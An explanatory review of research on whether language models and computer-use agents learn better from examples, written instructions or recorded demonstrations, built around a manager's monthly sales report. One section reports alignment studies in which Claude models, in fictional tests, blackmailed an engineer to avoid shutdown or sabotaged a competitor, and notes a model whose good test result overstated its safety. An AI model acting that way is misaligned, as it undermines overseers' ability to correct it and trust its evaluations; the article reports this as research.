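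The rules also suit telling because a teacher who knows the features can state each rule in a sentence. Sumers and colleagues point out that people who teach music, dance, cooking and medical procedures rely on demonstrations despite having large specialised vocabularies. None of the games included a skill like those, or even a judgement like sensing that a total is too high.

Teachers also had to use one method throughout, and the learners couldn't ask anything. In *The first crank of the cultural ratchet* (Chopra, Tessler and Goodman, 2019), teachers learned a logical rule from examples and then explained it to a student in free conversation, so the student could ask questions. The students were almost as accurate as their teachers and spent less time studying. The 2020 study suggests combining the two methods by starting with demonstrations and then correcting details in words, but it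 didn't test this. A manager could do this by attaching August's report and adding "the distributors must never get this".

Finally, the experimenters made the rules arbitrary, such as "pink circles are valuable", so that the learners' prior knowledge wouldn't help. A language model, however, has been trained on a lot of text about sales and returns, so it may need only one example to infer why August's total is lower than the ledger suggests. But it may wrongly infer the usual explanation when the company has an unusual one.

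## Experiments comparing examples with instructions for language models

Experiments on language models don't require us to generalise from human learners. But some of these experiments train the model on the examples instead of putting them in the prompt, and a manager who can only write prompts can't get the same gain.

### Training a model on a few emails

Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, wanted a model to write the way one particular person writes. Developers usually do this by *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model further, on a thousand or so examples. Few individuals would supply that many. Their method, DITTO, needs fewer than ten, because it assumes that the person's own text is better than anything the model writes:

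1. Fine-tune the model briefly on the examples, so that it roughly imitates them.
2. Have it write several answers of its own to the request behind each example.
3. Rank the texts, with the person's examples at the top, the newest answers below them and the answers of earlier versions at the bottom.
4. Draw pairs from this ranking and train the model to favour the higher text in each pair.
5. Return to step 2 with the updated model.

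Seven examples can produce many pairs this way. Of these, 70% compare the person's text with an answer from the current model, 20% compare it with an answer from an earlier version, and 10% compare a later version's answer with an earlier version's.

Step 4 uses a standard technique, direct preference optimisation, which minimises this loss:

L = −E[ log σ( α log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − α log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) ) ]

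Here x is the request, y_w the higher-ranked text and y_l the lower-ranked one. π is the probability the model now gives a text, and π_ref is the probability the original model gave it. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, α sets how much a change in probability counts, and E is the average over pairs. The loss falls when the person's text becomes more probable, and the model's own attempt less probable, than under the original model. If neither probability has changed, the loss is 0.69. With α = 1, doubling the probability of the person's email and halving that of the model's draft lowers the loss to 0.22.

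#### The user study

Shaikh and colleagues tried this with 16 people, many of them PhD students used to prompting. Each person chose four email tasks, such as asking an adviser for feedback, and wrote two example emails for each of two tasks. For the other two tasks, they compared emails from five methods in pairs, without knowing which method had produced which. They also wrote and revised a prompt of their own, which supplied one of the five. Each method took part in 128 comparisons:

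| Method | Model | Comparisons won | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO | Mistral 7B | 88 | 68.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the examples | Mistral 7B | 71 | 55.5% |
| Examples in the prompt | GPT-4 | 66 | 51.6% |
| Prompt written by the user | GPT-4 | 60 | 46.9% |
| Request only (zero-shot) | GPT-4 | 35 | 27.3% |

DITTO's lead over each of the other methods was statistically significant. But when examples and instructions were both given in the prompt, examples beat instructions by only six comparisons out of 128, which could easily be chance. Much of the advantage of examples therefore came from training on them. A separate test on the writing of 20 authors supports this, because it also compared prompting with training on the same model. With GPT-4 as the judge, Mistral 7B won 47% of its comparisons on emails and blog posts with the examples in its prompt, and 72% after training with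 DITTO. On news articles, it won 40% and 83%.

Both prompting methods easily beat the bare request, so the participants did put something useful into words, but they struggled to describe their style. When they wrote their examples by editing GPT-4's drafts, they often changed nearly half the text. Style is largely tacit, which favours examples over instructions. The study didn't test a requirement like the ban on emailing distributors, which a person can state in one sentence and a sample email may not reveal.

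Training also has drawbacks. DITTO took about 15 minutes to train on seven examples, and the trained model sometimes refused to write programs, replying that it didn't know how. Shaikh and colleagues fixed the refusals by switching off the added training for unrelated requests, which requires extra setup.

### The same examples with newer models

GPT-4 and Mistral 7B date from 2023. *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning* (Cho, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on 20 authors with two newer models, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, and compared the results with DITTO's. With only seven of the author's texts in its prompt, Claude 3 Sonnet beat DITTO in 74% of comparisons on emails and essays and 87% on news articles. GPT-4o beat DITTO in 77% of comparisons on news articles but only 43% on emails and essays.

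This shows that a user who can't train a model may be able to get as much by prompting a better one. It doesn't show that prompting is better than training, because DITTO still ran on the much smaller Mistral 7B. The judge was GPT-4o, and Cho and colleagues kept only the writers whose style it recognised most reliably, so people with a less distinctive style may gain less.

Cho and colleagues also added explanations to the examples. In their method, TICL, the model tries to write one of the author's texts, compares its attempt with the real one and describes how the style differs. The failed attempt and the explanation then go into the prompt. This raised the win rate against DITTO by 5 to 11 percentage points over plain examples, and the explanations accounted for up to 77% of the improvement. So the models had missed some of the information about style in the few examples, and describing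 the differences helped them use it.

### Do current models still gain from examples?

Recent models reason in writing before they answer, and they follow instructions far better than models from 2023 did. Several studies have tested whether examples in the prompt still help them.

*TextReasoningBench* (2026) compares prompts with four examples to prompts with none on text classification tasks. The examples mostly improved GPT-5.2's scores by 1% to 3%. The gain was larger on more subjective tasks, at nearly 4% for detecting sarcasm. A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, often gained more than 10%, though its score fell by about 4% in one test.

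*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) tested how well GPT-5 could predict which of two research ideas would work better. Giving it three examples barely changed its accuracy, which went from 57.7% to 57.9% at the lowest reasoning setting and from 61.1% to 60.4% at the highest. Much smaller models did better than GPT-5 after training on thousands of pairs of ideas. Three pairs can show what a prediction looks like, but they contain little information about what makes research succeed.

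Examples can also lower accuracy. In *From Harm to Help* (2025), reasoning models attempted problems from a mathematics competition after reading worked solutions to related problems. One worked solution lowered accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) reports smaller drops and concludes that worked examples mainly show strong models how to format the answer.

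The number of examples that works best varies between models too. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) found that it ranged from none to eight across five models. With two examples, Llama 3.1 8B gained 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the larger Llama 3.3 70B lost 0.27. Some comparisons also favor examples. *TransMode-LLM* (2026) finds that examples help most models predict how people will travel, but it tests several numbers of examples and compares only the best one for each model with the bare request. Even so, some models did better with no examples.

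Most of these tests provide little evidence about whether examples would help with the sales report. A competition problem is fully specified, so an example can't add a missing requirement and can only help the model solve the problem or distract it. A model can't work out by reasoning alone whether the manager's company counts orders by invoice date, but it can infer this from August's report and ledger. The larger gains on subjective tasks fit this explanation, since whoever labelled the texts had to decide what counted as sarcasm. A direct test would give a current model tasks with requirements that only the user knows, and compare its results with and without examples. The style experiments come closest to that.

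### Examples that narrow down the rule

The number of examples matters less than which rules they exclude. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, illustrate this with a prompt that lists "Japan → Tokyo" and "France → Paris" and then asks about the USA. Both examples fit the rules "capital" and "largest city", so the answer could be Washington or New York. If the examples were "Australia → Sydney" and "Turkey → Istanbul" instead, only "largest city" would fit.

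They tested the idea by giving models a country and asking for its sport. The prompt didn't say how the researchers had matched the two, so the model had to infer this from examples. *Ambiguous* examples fitted several plausible rules. *Identifying* examples used distinctive national or traditional sports, which pointed to one. The test questions were the same for both. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-235B, answered this share correctly:

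| Number of examples | Ambiguous examples | Identifying examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26.5% | 42.1% |
| 4 | 26.7% | 54.2% |
| 8 | 20.2% | 60.2% |

Two identifying examples did better than eight ambiguous ones, and adding ambiguous examples didn't help. The smaller model, Qwen3-30B, got 16% right with eight ambiguous examples and 56% with eight identifying ones. In a second task, which matched companies with people such as their founders, identifying examples again did better at every number of examples, but the gap didn't always grow as examples were added. For the larger model, it narrowed slightly, from 23 percentage points with two examples to 20 with eight.

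The researchers sorted these examples by judgement, and each pool held only ten, so the pools may have differed in other ways. A second experiment avoids this problem by using arithmetic. The hidden rule is addition, subtraction or multiplication, with every result reduced to its remainder after division by 17. The pair (0, 0) gives 0 under all three rules, so seeing that result, however often, doesn't help identify the rule. The pair (5, 2) gives 7, 3 or 10 respectively. Each answer shown is correct 95% of the time and is otherwise one of the other 16 numbers, chosen at random. Seeing (5, 2) → 7 is thus 0.95 ÷ (0.05/16) = 304 times as probable under addition as under either of the other two rules.

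Tong and colleagues trained small networks to infer the rule from such examples. After eight examples, the networks' average error was 0.06 when every example was identifying and 0.45 when about a quarter were. This matches their theory, in which an ideal learner's error eventually shrinks at least as fast as βe^(−αN), where N is the number of examples, β is a constant and α measures how much evidence each example provides against the closest rival rule. If α is zero, adding examples has no effect. A real model has additional error, which more examples may not remove.

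In the sales report, an order placed on the 30th and invoiced on the 2nd is an identifying example because it shows whether the report counts sales by order date or invoice date. But the manager has to know which rules the agent might confuse in order to choose a month with such an order, and a manager who can list the likely mistakes could often just write them down for the agent.

### Training on behaviour and on reasons

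Developers face the same ambiguity when they train a model on examples of good behaviour. A thousand conversations in which an assistant behaves well may fit both the rule "act ethically" and the rule "refuse when the situation looks like this one".

Anthropic tested its models in fictional dilemmas where an agent could, for example, blackmail an engineer who was about to shut it down, or sabotage a competitor's work. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes several attempts to train Claude Sonnet 4 out of such behaviour. The first attempt used about 10,000 conversations in which the assistant faced similar dilemmas and did nothing wrong, but it reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%.

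They then produced new conversations with an extra instruction that encouraged the assistant to think about its values, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant behaved well in both sets, but in the second it was more likely to explain why. Training on the second set reduced the rate to about 3%, and training on nearly three times as much data lowered it to about 1%.

A third set, quite unlike the tests, consisted of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice that follows the constitution, Anthropic's document on the values it wants Claude to have. This set contained 3 million tokens (pieces of text, often a word or part of one), compared with 85 million in the largest set of test-like dilemmas. It worked about as well on the original tests and better on a broader assessment of the model's behaviour.

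Training on cases similar to the test generalised less well. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such cases, and it almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on those cases. Sonnet 4.5's test result therefore made it look safer than it was.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs before any training on conversations. In one experiment, this lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Anthropic has proposed a similar method, model spec midtraining, which trains a model on documents explaining the intended principles before training it on demonstrations. The hypothesis is that demonstrations alone don't establish which general principle the developer meant.

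These are a company's results on its own models, mostly from its own tests. They don't cleanly separate the effect of reasons from the effect of examples, because the assistant's reasons were part of the examples, and the conversations with reasons may also have been better in other ways. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit the constitution more closely, the misbehaviour rate rose from about 1% to 19%. Both versions contained advice, so the quality of the reasoning seems to matter a great deal.

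Training a model on millions of tokens about ethics is also very different from prompting an agent to handle one office report, but a similar effect in a prompt is plausible. August's address list shows that two distributors didn't receive the report. An agent that was also given the reason, "They mustn't see our margins", would know what to do about a supplier who joins the list in October.

### Do examples and instructions work the same way inside a model?

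If a model turned examples and instructions into the same internal signal, giving it both might add little to giving it one. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) looked for such a signal using about 50 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. They examined *attention heads*, the parts of a model that carry information from one position in the text to another.

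The researchers first record each attention head's average output when the model succeeds at a task after reading examples. Next, they give the model examples with scrambled answers, which normally make it fail. They replace one head's output at a time with its recorded average and measure how much more probable the right answer becomes. They add up the average outputs of the 20 most helpful heads to get a *function vector*. Adding this vector to the model's internal state can make it perform the task without any useful examples. For the instruction version, they record the heads' outputs while the model follows a written instruction, and use irrelevant text in place of the scrambled examples.

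Both methods worked, and instruction vectors raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models on prompts that contained no instruction. But the two methods picked out mostly different heads. They shared 7 of the top 20 in both versions of a Llama model with 3 billion weights, and 4 of the top 20 in both versions of one with 8 billion. This overlap is still more than chance, since these models have hundreds of heads and two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one on average.

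Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one, which suggests that examples and instructions give a model partly different information. But in some cases adding the same vector twice helped about as much, so part of the benefit may come from adding a larger vector. The study covers only small models and tasks with very short answers. It offers some support for putting both examples and instructions in a prompt, but it doesn't show how much a current agent would gain.

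### When to show, tell or do both

*Assessing Readability with LLMs* (Thieffry and Martinc, 2026) tested examples and instructions together on a more practical task by having five recent open models judge the school grade or reading level of a text. One example per level improved the results substantially, even though the prompt already defined each level in words. A second and third example added little. Removing the definitions also made every model perform worse when the models answered without reasoning first. For one model, the correlation between its ranking of the texts and the correct ranking fell from 0.60 to 0.47.

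Examples help convey tacit requirements, such as the style of an email, and words that a company uses in its own way. Tong and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B addition problems written with a multiplication sign, so that the instruction contradicted the answers. As the number of examples grew, the model's confidence in the right digits became steadier. When each example used a different wrong sign, its confidence kept fluctuating, even with many examples. They tested only one sum this way, but the result suggests that an agent could learn from August's report what "sales" means in this office, provided the manager uses the word consistently.

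Written instructions are still necessary for cases the examples don't cover, such as partial returns if August had none. Instructions are enough when the model already knows how to do the task. In that case examples take up space in the prompt, and *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) finds that even correct ones can make the model less accurate than a request without examples. A manager who can state a rule in one sentence should therefore do so, and add an example if the sentence leaves borderline cases unclear.

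A manager who provides both instructions and an example can explain the reason for a rule and point out any known mistakes in August's report, so that the agent doesn't copy them. The agent could also list the rules it has inferred before it starts, so that the manager can check them. A rule such as "count orders by order date" is easier to spot in a list than in a finished total. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) similarly uses a model to turn a person's writing into a description of their preferences and refine it over several rounds.

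## Recorded demonstrations for agents that operate software

The manager can record the steps that produce a report instead of giving the agent a finished one. Researchers call this *programming by demonstration*. A person performs a task, and software turns the recording into a procedure it can repeat. The idea is much older than language models, and Allen Cypher's *Watch What I Do* (1993) and Henry Lieberman's *Your Wish Is My Command* (2001) are collections on the subject. As Xing, Lin and Lieberman explain in *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* (2026), the classic systems looked for loops and repeated sequences in a recording and tried to work out which values to generalise.

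Working out what to generalise was always difficult because a recording covers only one occasion. Like the deleted refund, it fits many rules. Suppose the manager makes September's report in October and types "September" into the file name. The next time, the program could type "September" again, the current month or the previous month.

Early web recorders such as CoScripter also struggled when a page's layout changed, according to Li and colleagues. An agent built on a language model copes better because it can look for the button labelled "Export" even if the button has moved. It will probably also infer that "September" means the month the report covers, but it is much less likely to infer why the manager typed four addresses into the email by hand.

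### From a recording to a skill

Turning a recording into a skill starts with capturing events. Alloy, the system by Li and colleagues, works in a web browser and logs clicks, typed text, submitted forms and page changes, along with details of what the person clicked. It ignores clicks on empty background and logs text only after the person finishes typing. *Work2Skill* (2026) describes a recorder for the whole desktop that saves video, key presses and mouse actions. Where possible, it also saves the accessibility tree, a list of on-screen buttons and fields that software for blind users relies on. Without that list, the recording gives only the position of a click, and a model has to work out from the picture that the manager unticked "return".

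Next, the software groups the events into subgoals. Xing and colleagues do this with fixed rules, such as starting a new group when the person moves to a different part of the interface or switches from navigating to typing. The manager's sixty or so clicks and keystrokes might become five subgoals: open the ledger, remove unwanted orders, calculate the totals, save the report, and email it.

The software then has to separate the values that change each month from those that stay the same. In Alloy, one model replaces specifics such as product names and web addresses with placeholders, and another fills the placeholders in from the user's next request. Some of the manager's actions are easier to generalise than others:

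| Recorded action | What the skill could say | What the recording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the invoice date to 1–30 September | Set the invoice date to the month of the report | Very little |
| Unticks the status "return" | Leave out returned orders | Whether partial returns count |
| Deletes rows 12, 40 and 41 | Delete the test orders | How to recognise a test order |
| Types four managers' addresses | Email the regional managers | Whether anyone must never receive it |

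In *Work2Skill*, an agent writes the procedure as a text file. It looks up particular screenshots or stretches of video as questions come up, rather than reading the whole recording at once, and can go back to them after writing a draft. It is instructed to keep the rules for selecting items, the calculations, the order of steps that depend on each other, and visible checks that the work is complete. If the recording leaves something open, the agent should add a check for the next run or state the limitation in the file. An automatic test then checks the file's structure but doesn't run the procedure to see whether it works.

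Finally, the user reviews the resulting procedure, which Alloy displays as a graph. Each node is a subtask with its own prompt and browser agent. Arrows connect a subtask to those that need its output, and subtasks that don't depend on each other run at the same time. The user can add or delete nodes, reconnect them, rewrite a prompt or record one subtask again. One user noticed the wrong departure details in the output and corrected the prompt of the node that caused the error. The sales manager could use this step to fill in the last column of the table, for instance by adding "never send this to the distributors" to the email node.

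### A user study of demonstrations and prompts

Li and colleagues tested Alloy with 12 people aged 20 to 24, nearly all of whom had used web agents before. Each person did three tasks: posting about a trip on social media, planning a weekend away, and gathering news about changes to US visa rules. They demonstrated one task to Alloy, wrote prompts for a single agent for another, and built the workflow graph by hand for the remaining one. The combinations rotated, so four people did each task with each method. The participants judged for themselves whether the first result was satisfactory:

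| Task | Demonstration | Prompts | Hand-built workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media posts | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Trip planning | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Visa news | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| All tasks | 9 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

A lead of two results out of 12 could easily be due to chance. It also comes entirely from the social media task, which the researchers considered the easiest. On the two harder tasks, prompting produced six satisfactory results and demonstrating produced five.

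The hand-built workflows, made without any demonstration, did at least as well as the demonstrations on every task. Both methods split the work among several agents, while prompting used only one. So some of Alloy's advantage over prompting may come from dividing up the task.

The paper's claim that demonstrations captured people's intent better than the other two methods therefore depends on ratings and interviews. On the two harder tasks, people rated their overall experience at 6.1 out of 7 with demonstrations and 4.0 with prompts (p = 0.015). They also rated cognitive demand lower with demonstrations, at 1.8 compared with 3.5 (p = 0.037). Each average comes from only eight ratings, and the differences in mental demand, time pressure, workload and stress weren't significant.

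The interviews suggest one reason people liked demonstrating. Several participants began without a complete plan and worked out the details as they went. By Berry and Wing's reasoning, a manager who records the report goes through the task carefully a second time, which the manager would skip by typing a request. The manager might notice the distributors while filling in the address line.

Most participants didn't check the workflow while recording, though. Only two of the 12 noticed the graph changing as they worked, so a system can't count on users to catch its misreadings before they finish.

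All 12 adapted their workflow to a similar task, such as a trip to another city, by typing a new instruction, and needed at most two attempts. That is encouraging for a monthly report, where the main change is the month. But Alloy's workflows don't yet support conditions, loops or error recovery. A rule such as "leave out returns unless a replacement went out in the same month" would have to go into a node's prompt, and the manager would probably have to write it.

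### Does grouping the steps help?

Xing and colleagues tested whether the format of a recording matters when its content stays the same. They gave 85 Google Slides editing tasks to Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. The requests were vague in 43 of the tasks, such as "make this slide look more professional", and precise in the other 42.

Each task had five versions. One contained only the request, and another added a *flat log*, a numbered list of clicks and keystrokes. The fullest version grouped the same actions under named subgoals, described the state before and after each group, and marked the values that could vary. The remaining two tested parts of this format separately. One had the groups but no state descriptions or marked values, and the other was a flat log that labeled each step by type. The agent attempted each version of a task three times and passed if it succeeded at least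 twice.

On the vague tasks, the pass rate was 76.7% with only the request, 86.0% with a flat log and 90.7% with grouped steps. The improvement over the request alone was statistically significant for grouped steps (p = 0.03) but not for the flat log (p = 0.29). The paper concludes that software should always group recorded steps.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The right comparison is between grouped steps and the flat log, which led to different outcomes on only two of the 43 tasks. Both differences favoured grouping, but two differences would favour the same format half the time by chance. On vague tasks, the agent succeeded in 102 of 129 runs with only the request, 110 with the flat log and 113 with the fullest format.

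The agent had also passed both of those tasks without any demonstration, so grouping prevented the demonstration from doing harm. One of the tasks asked for a consistent title and subtitle, and the flat log apparently made the agent confuse the steps for the two. On the six tasks that the agent passed only after seeing a demonstration, the flat log worked equally well, and the agent succeeded in all 18 runs with it. In one of these tasks, the agent learned the keyboard shortcut for a new slide.

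A program does the grouping automatically, and grouping makes the procedure easier for a person to check. A developer therefore has good reason to do it even if the effect on the agent is small.

On the precise tasks, demonstrations made no overall difference, with pass rates between 85.7% and 88.1% in all five versions. But these averages include two tasks whose recordings contained colours or positions that didn't match the request. The agent passed both tasks in every run without a recording and failed both in every run with one, presumably because it copied the wrong values. Telling which parts of a recording are general is an old problem, and grouping the steps didn't solve it.

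Marking the values that vary had no measurable benefit either. This is unsurprising because each task came with a recording of that same task, so the agent usually had no values to change. The result doesn't show whether marking them helps an agent reuse September's recording in October, when the values have changed.

The scoring also barely measures whether an agent met unstated requirements. The program counted a title and subtitle as consistent if they had the same size and weight, whatever those were, so an agent could pass with a font the user hated. The experiment therefore measures whether a recording helps an agent operate the software, not whether it conveys what the user wanted.

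### Longer office tasks

*UI-Mate* (2026), a report from the Chinese company Tencent, tests recordings on much longer jobs. Tasks in its office benchmark involve several applications, such as finding a job candidate in one program, checking a calendar in another and sending an invitation from a third. The agent receives the recording as a checklist of subtasks, with detailed steps only for the current one, because showing all the steps at once could confuse it about how far it had got. If the recording conflicts with what is on the live screen, the screen takes priority.

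The team tested its 27-billion-parameter model on 33 of these tasks, running each task three times with only the instruction and three times with a recording of the same task. With the recording, the number of runs that met every condition rose from 17 to 35 out of 99, and the average score with partial credit rose from 67.9% to 81.1%. Without a recording, the agent often stopped after finishing part of the job. It completed more of the work when it had one, and took about a quarter more steps.

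In one task from a smaller test on game development, an agent had to set which bullet a character fires. Without a recording, it found the right file but attached it to one copy of the character instead of changing the character's template. The two operations look nearly identical on the screen, so the agent treated the task as complete. When given a recording of a person opening the template, the agent did the same.

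In a further test, the team chose 30 tasks that the model had failed but a stronger agent could solve. Recordings raised the average score from 40.3% to 65.8%, but the agent did worse on four tasks. The team suspects that it sometimes misapplied the recorded procedure or followed it even when it conflicted with what was on the screen.

A stronger agent made the recordings for the 33 office tasks. No user with private preferences was involved, so the recordings could show how to navigate the applications but not what a particular person wants. Each recording also showed the same task the agent then performed. The team has also collected 45 human recordings of related tasks, but has tried only ten of them, in a pilot. In that pilot, recordings helped overall once the team repeated the demonstrated part as many times as the new task needed, though the results weren't yet stable.

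### Reusing a skill when the details change

A recurring task, such as a monthly report, changes slightly each time. *Work2Skill* tests reuse more directly, using 350 recordings of people completing tasks from two existing benchmarks. The 64 recordings of personal and office tasks average about two minutes, and the 286 of general computer tasks average about 80 seconds. The researchers discarded any recordings that ended in the wrong state or missed important steps.

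Four models each turned the recordings into skills and then attempted the tasks with and without them. They also used the 64 office skills, unchanged, on new versions of the same tasks. A flight booking might have a different destination, date and seat preference, for example. Average scores out of 100 changed as follows, with the score without a skill first:

| Model | Office tasks | General computer tasks | Office tasks with new details |
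|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74.7 → 85.3 | 74.5 → 82.0 | 73.5 → 81.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.5 → 86.2 | 79.2 → 82.3 | 83.3 → 87.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.4 → 44.6 | 32.5 → 36.4 | 42.9 → 51.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24.3 → 34.1 | 27.5 → 33.4 | 27.8 → 36.3 |

The skills raised every model's score in every test. On the recorded tasks, the gains ranged from 4.67 to 10.54 points for office work and from 3.11 to 7.50 for general computer use. The gains were about as large when the details of the tasks changed, at 3.93 to 8.64 points, so the skills were useful beyond the exact tasks recorded.

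These scores include partial credit, which the sales manager wouldn't give to a report sent to the distributors. Claude Opus 4.8 fully completed 42% of the original office tasks without skills and 50% with them, and no other model did better. On the tasks with new details, skills raised the full completion rate by about nine percentage points, or six tasks out of 64, for three of the models.

How the software converts a recording into text seems to matter a great deal. *Work2Skill* also compares its skills with the output of two earlier methods, *ShowUI-Aloha* (2026) and *Demo2Tutorial*, on the same recordings. With the *ShowUI-Aloha* text, all four models did slightly worse on the general computer tasks than they did with no recording. The researchers had to adapt both methods to supply only text, so the original versions might do better.

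In one task, a user wanted a table for ten at a particular restaurant, three other restaurants as fallbacks and two saved as favourites. With text from either of the earlier methods, GPT-5.5 made the main booking but did not finish the rest, and scored 55 out of 100. It scored 100 with the *Work2Skill* version, which included instructions to deal with the fallbacks before confirming the booking and to recheck fields that might have reset. A skill for the sales report would similarly need to put the check on recipients before the step that sends the email.

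A manager with a cheap agent could have a better model write the skill. Qwen3.5-9B did slightly better on the office tasks with skills written by GPT-5.5 than with its own. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, scored only about one point more with Qwen3.5-9B's skills than with no skill.

Changing a destination is still easier than handling a case that wasn't in the recording. If September had no partial returns, the recording provides no basis for a rule about them, and the tests with new details don't show what an agent would do with one in October. The manager would have to correct the skill then or record a month that includes a partial return.

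### Recording compared with writing instructions

These gains don't show that recording a task works better than writing down how to do it. *Work2Skill* compares its skills with no skill and with other ways of processing recordings. *UI-Mate* compares recordings with the request alone, as do Xing and colleagues. In all three, the agent with a recording has more information than the agent without one.

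The agent in *Work2Skill* reads a text file when it does the task and doesn't see the recording. The gain comes from the instructions in the file, and a person who knew the procedure well could perhaps have written much the same instructions.

Only Li and colleagues compared demonstrations with having users put their wishes into words, and with 12 participants they found no clear difference in results. A better test would ask people who do a task regularly to spend equal time either recording it or writing instructions. The agent would then do the next occurrence of the task, and the researchers would check the result against requirements that only those people knew. In *Work2Skill*, the people who made the recordings started from the same written task as the agent, so they had few private requirements to pass on.

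Recording should still work better for requirements that people follow by habit but forget to mention, while writing should work better for prohibitions and for cases that didn't arise during the recording. Since a skill is text, the manager can use both methods by recording the report and then editing the draft.

### Screen recording in commercial products

OpenAI and Anthropic now sell tools that work this way. OpenAI announced Record & Replay on 18 June 2026, according to Times of AI, as a feature of Codex, its agent for programming and other computer work. Anthropic introduced "Record a skill" for its Claude app later that summer. Both tools run only on Macs, and OpenAI initially did not offer its tool in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom or Switzerland.

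With OpenAI's tool, the user describes the task, approves the recording, does the work and presses stop. Codex then drafts a skill that explains when to use it, what inputs it needs, which steps to follow and how to check the result. OpenAI's *Record & Replay* guide advises users to mention beforehand which inputs might vary. For the sales report, the user would say that the month varies, which would clarify what "September" in the file name means.

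The guide also tells users to refine the skill afterwards by adding "hidden preferences that matter", such as naming conventions and decision points. So OpenAI doesn't expect the recording to capture everything, and the user still has to remember some requirements and write them down.

#### Narration and review

Anthropic's tool can also record the user's voice. The company's *How to create custom skills* recommends talking through the work, because narration can explain why the user skips a step or how they choose between two options. The manager could say "I'm typing these addresses in because the Sales list includes distributors, and they mustn't see our margins". That takes a few seconds and gives the agent a rule and a reason that the screen doesn't show.

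The newsletter Verses Over Variables says that OpenAI's recorder leaves out narration, which it calls the more valuable half of a demonstration. This seems plausible, because a manager who narrates explains the task while showing it. But none of the experiments above compared recordings with and without narration, and people may not explain habits they no longer notice.

In both products, the user can read and change the skill. Claude proposes a draft, which the user can expand and then save or dismiss. If the recording overlaps with an existing skill, Claude suggests changes to that skill, so the manager could record a month with partial returns to extend the original procedure. A recording can last up to about ten minutes, which may be too short for a report that involves chasing missing invoices.

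A wrong rule is easier to spot in a skill than in a finished total, but a missing rule is hard to notice in either. The same is true of a list of inferred rules.

#### Privacy

A recording of the sales report would show customers' names, profit margins and perhaps an incoming message from a colleague. Anthropic warns that its tool captures everything on the screen and anything the user says, and advises people to close private files and conversations first. Anthropic doesn't keep the video and audio after Claude has reviewed them, but a set of screenshots stays with the task until the user deletes it. OpenAI's guide recommends realistic inputs without secrets or sensitive data, and doesn't specify how long the company keeps a recording.

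Li and colleagues raise the same concern about Alloy, whose logs can contain passwords and the content of private pages. They suggest processing recordings on the user's own computer and removing sensitive fields. Removing fields could also remove useful evidence. In the sales report, if the manager recognises test orders by the customer's name, a recording with the names blanked out shows only that three rows disappeared.

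#### Testing a recorded skill

Neither company's guide reports how often skills from recordings work, or how they compare with skills that people write. *Work2Skill* mentions both products but doesn't test them, and its results come from a different recorder and a different way of writing skills.

A manager can run a small test without waiting for published results. The agent can use the new skill on August's ledger, and the manager can compare its totals with those in the existing August report. This would expose a wrong date filter or a missed return. During the test, the agent should save the email as a draft because the distributors are still on the Sales list.

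## Tests of whether agents ask the right questions

A manager who records the report without explaining why the distributors are missing could still answer immediately if the agent asked, "Should everyone on this list see the margins?" But the agent has to notice the gap and ask a question the manager can answer before it sends the email. Most of the evidence on whether agents do this comes from tests in which a language model plays the user.

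### An early study with real people

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) compared a model's questions with requests that people wrote themselves. The 388 participants had to convey which online articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a program should accept as valid.

Some participants wrote a short paragraph. Others spent five minutes answering GPT-4, which asked yes-or-no questions, asked open questions or invented cases for them to judge, such as an odd-looking address. For the articles only, two further groups labelled real examples. GPT-4 then read what each person had provided and predicted that person's answers to new cases. If it predicted an 80% chance that someone would want to read an article, and the person did, it scored 0.8. The researchers measured the improvement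 after every minute, so a method's score also depended on how quickly it worked.

Yes-or-no questions did better than the written paragraphs on all three topics, though the sample was too small to rule out chance on the stolen-bread topic. The other kinds of question were less consistent. Questions did better in 6 of 10 comparisons, or 7 of 10 when speed counted. For the articles, GPT-4's questions also worked significantly better than labelled examples. Participants generally rated answering questions as less mentally demanding than writing, especially when they only had to say yes or no.

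For the email addresses, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the paragraphs than with no information. The difference may be noise, but some people's written rules didn't match their own judgements. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk and later accepted one that ended in .edu. A manager who writes "leave out all returns" may likewise be forgetting about exchanges, and a question about a specific exchange would reveal that.

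This is an early result from GPT-4, which current models have far surpassed. The participants also had nothing else to do for those five minutes. The model had been told to ask questions, whereas an agent halfway through a report has to decide for itself whether to stop and ask.

### How the newer tests are built

Newer tests mostly follow the same procedure:

1. Take a task with complete instructions and automatic checks on the result.
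2. Remove or alter some of the information.
3. Give the missing information to a simulated user.
4. Let the agent work, then score both the result and the questions.

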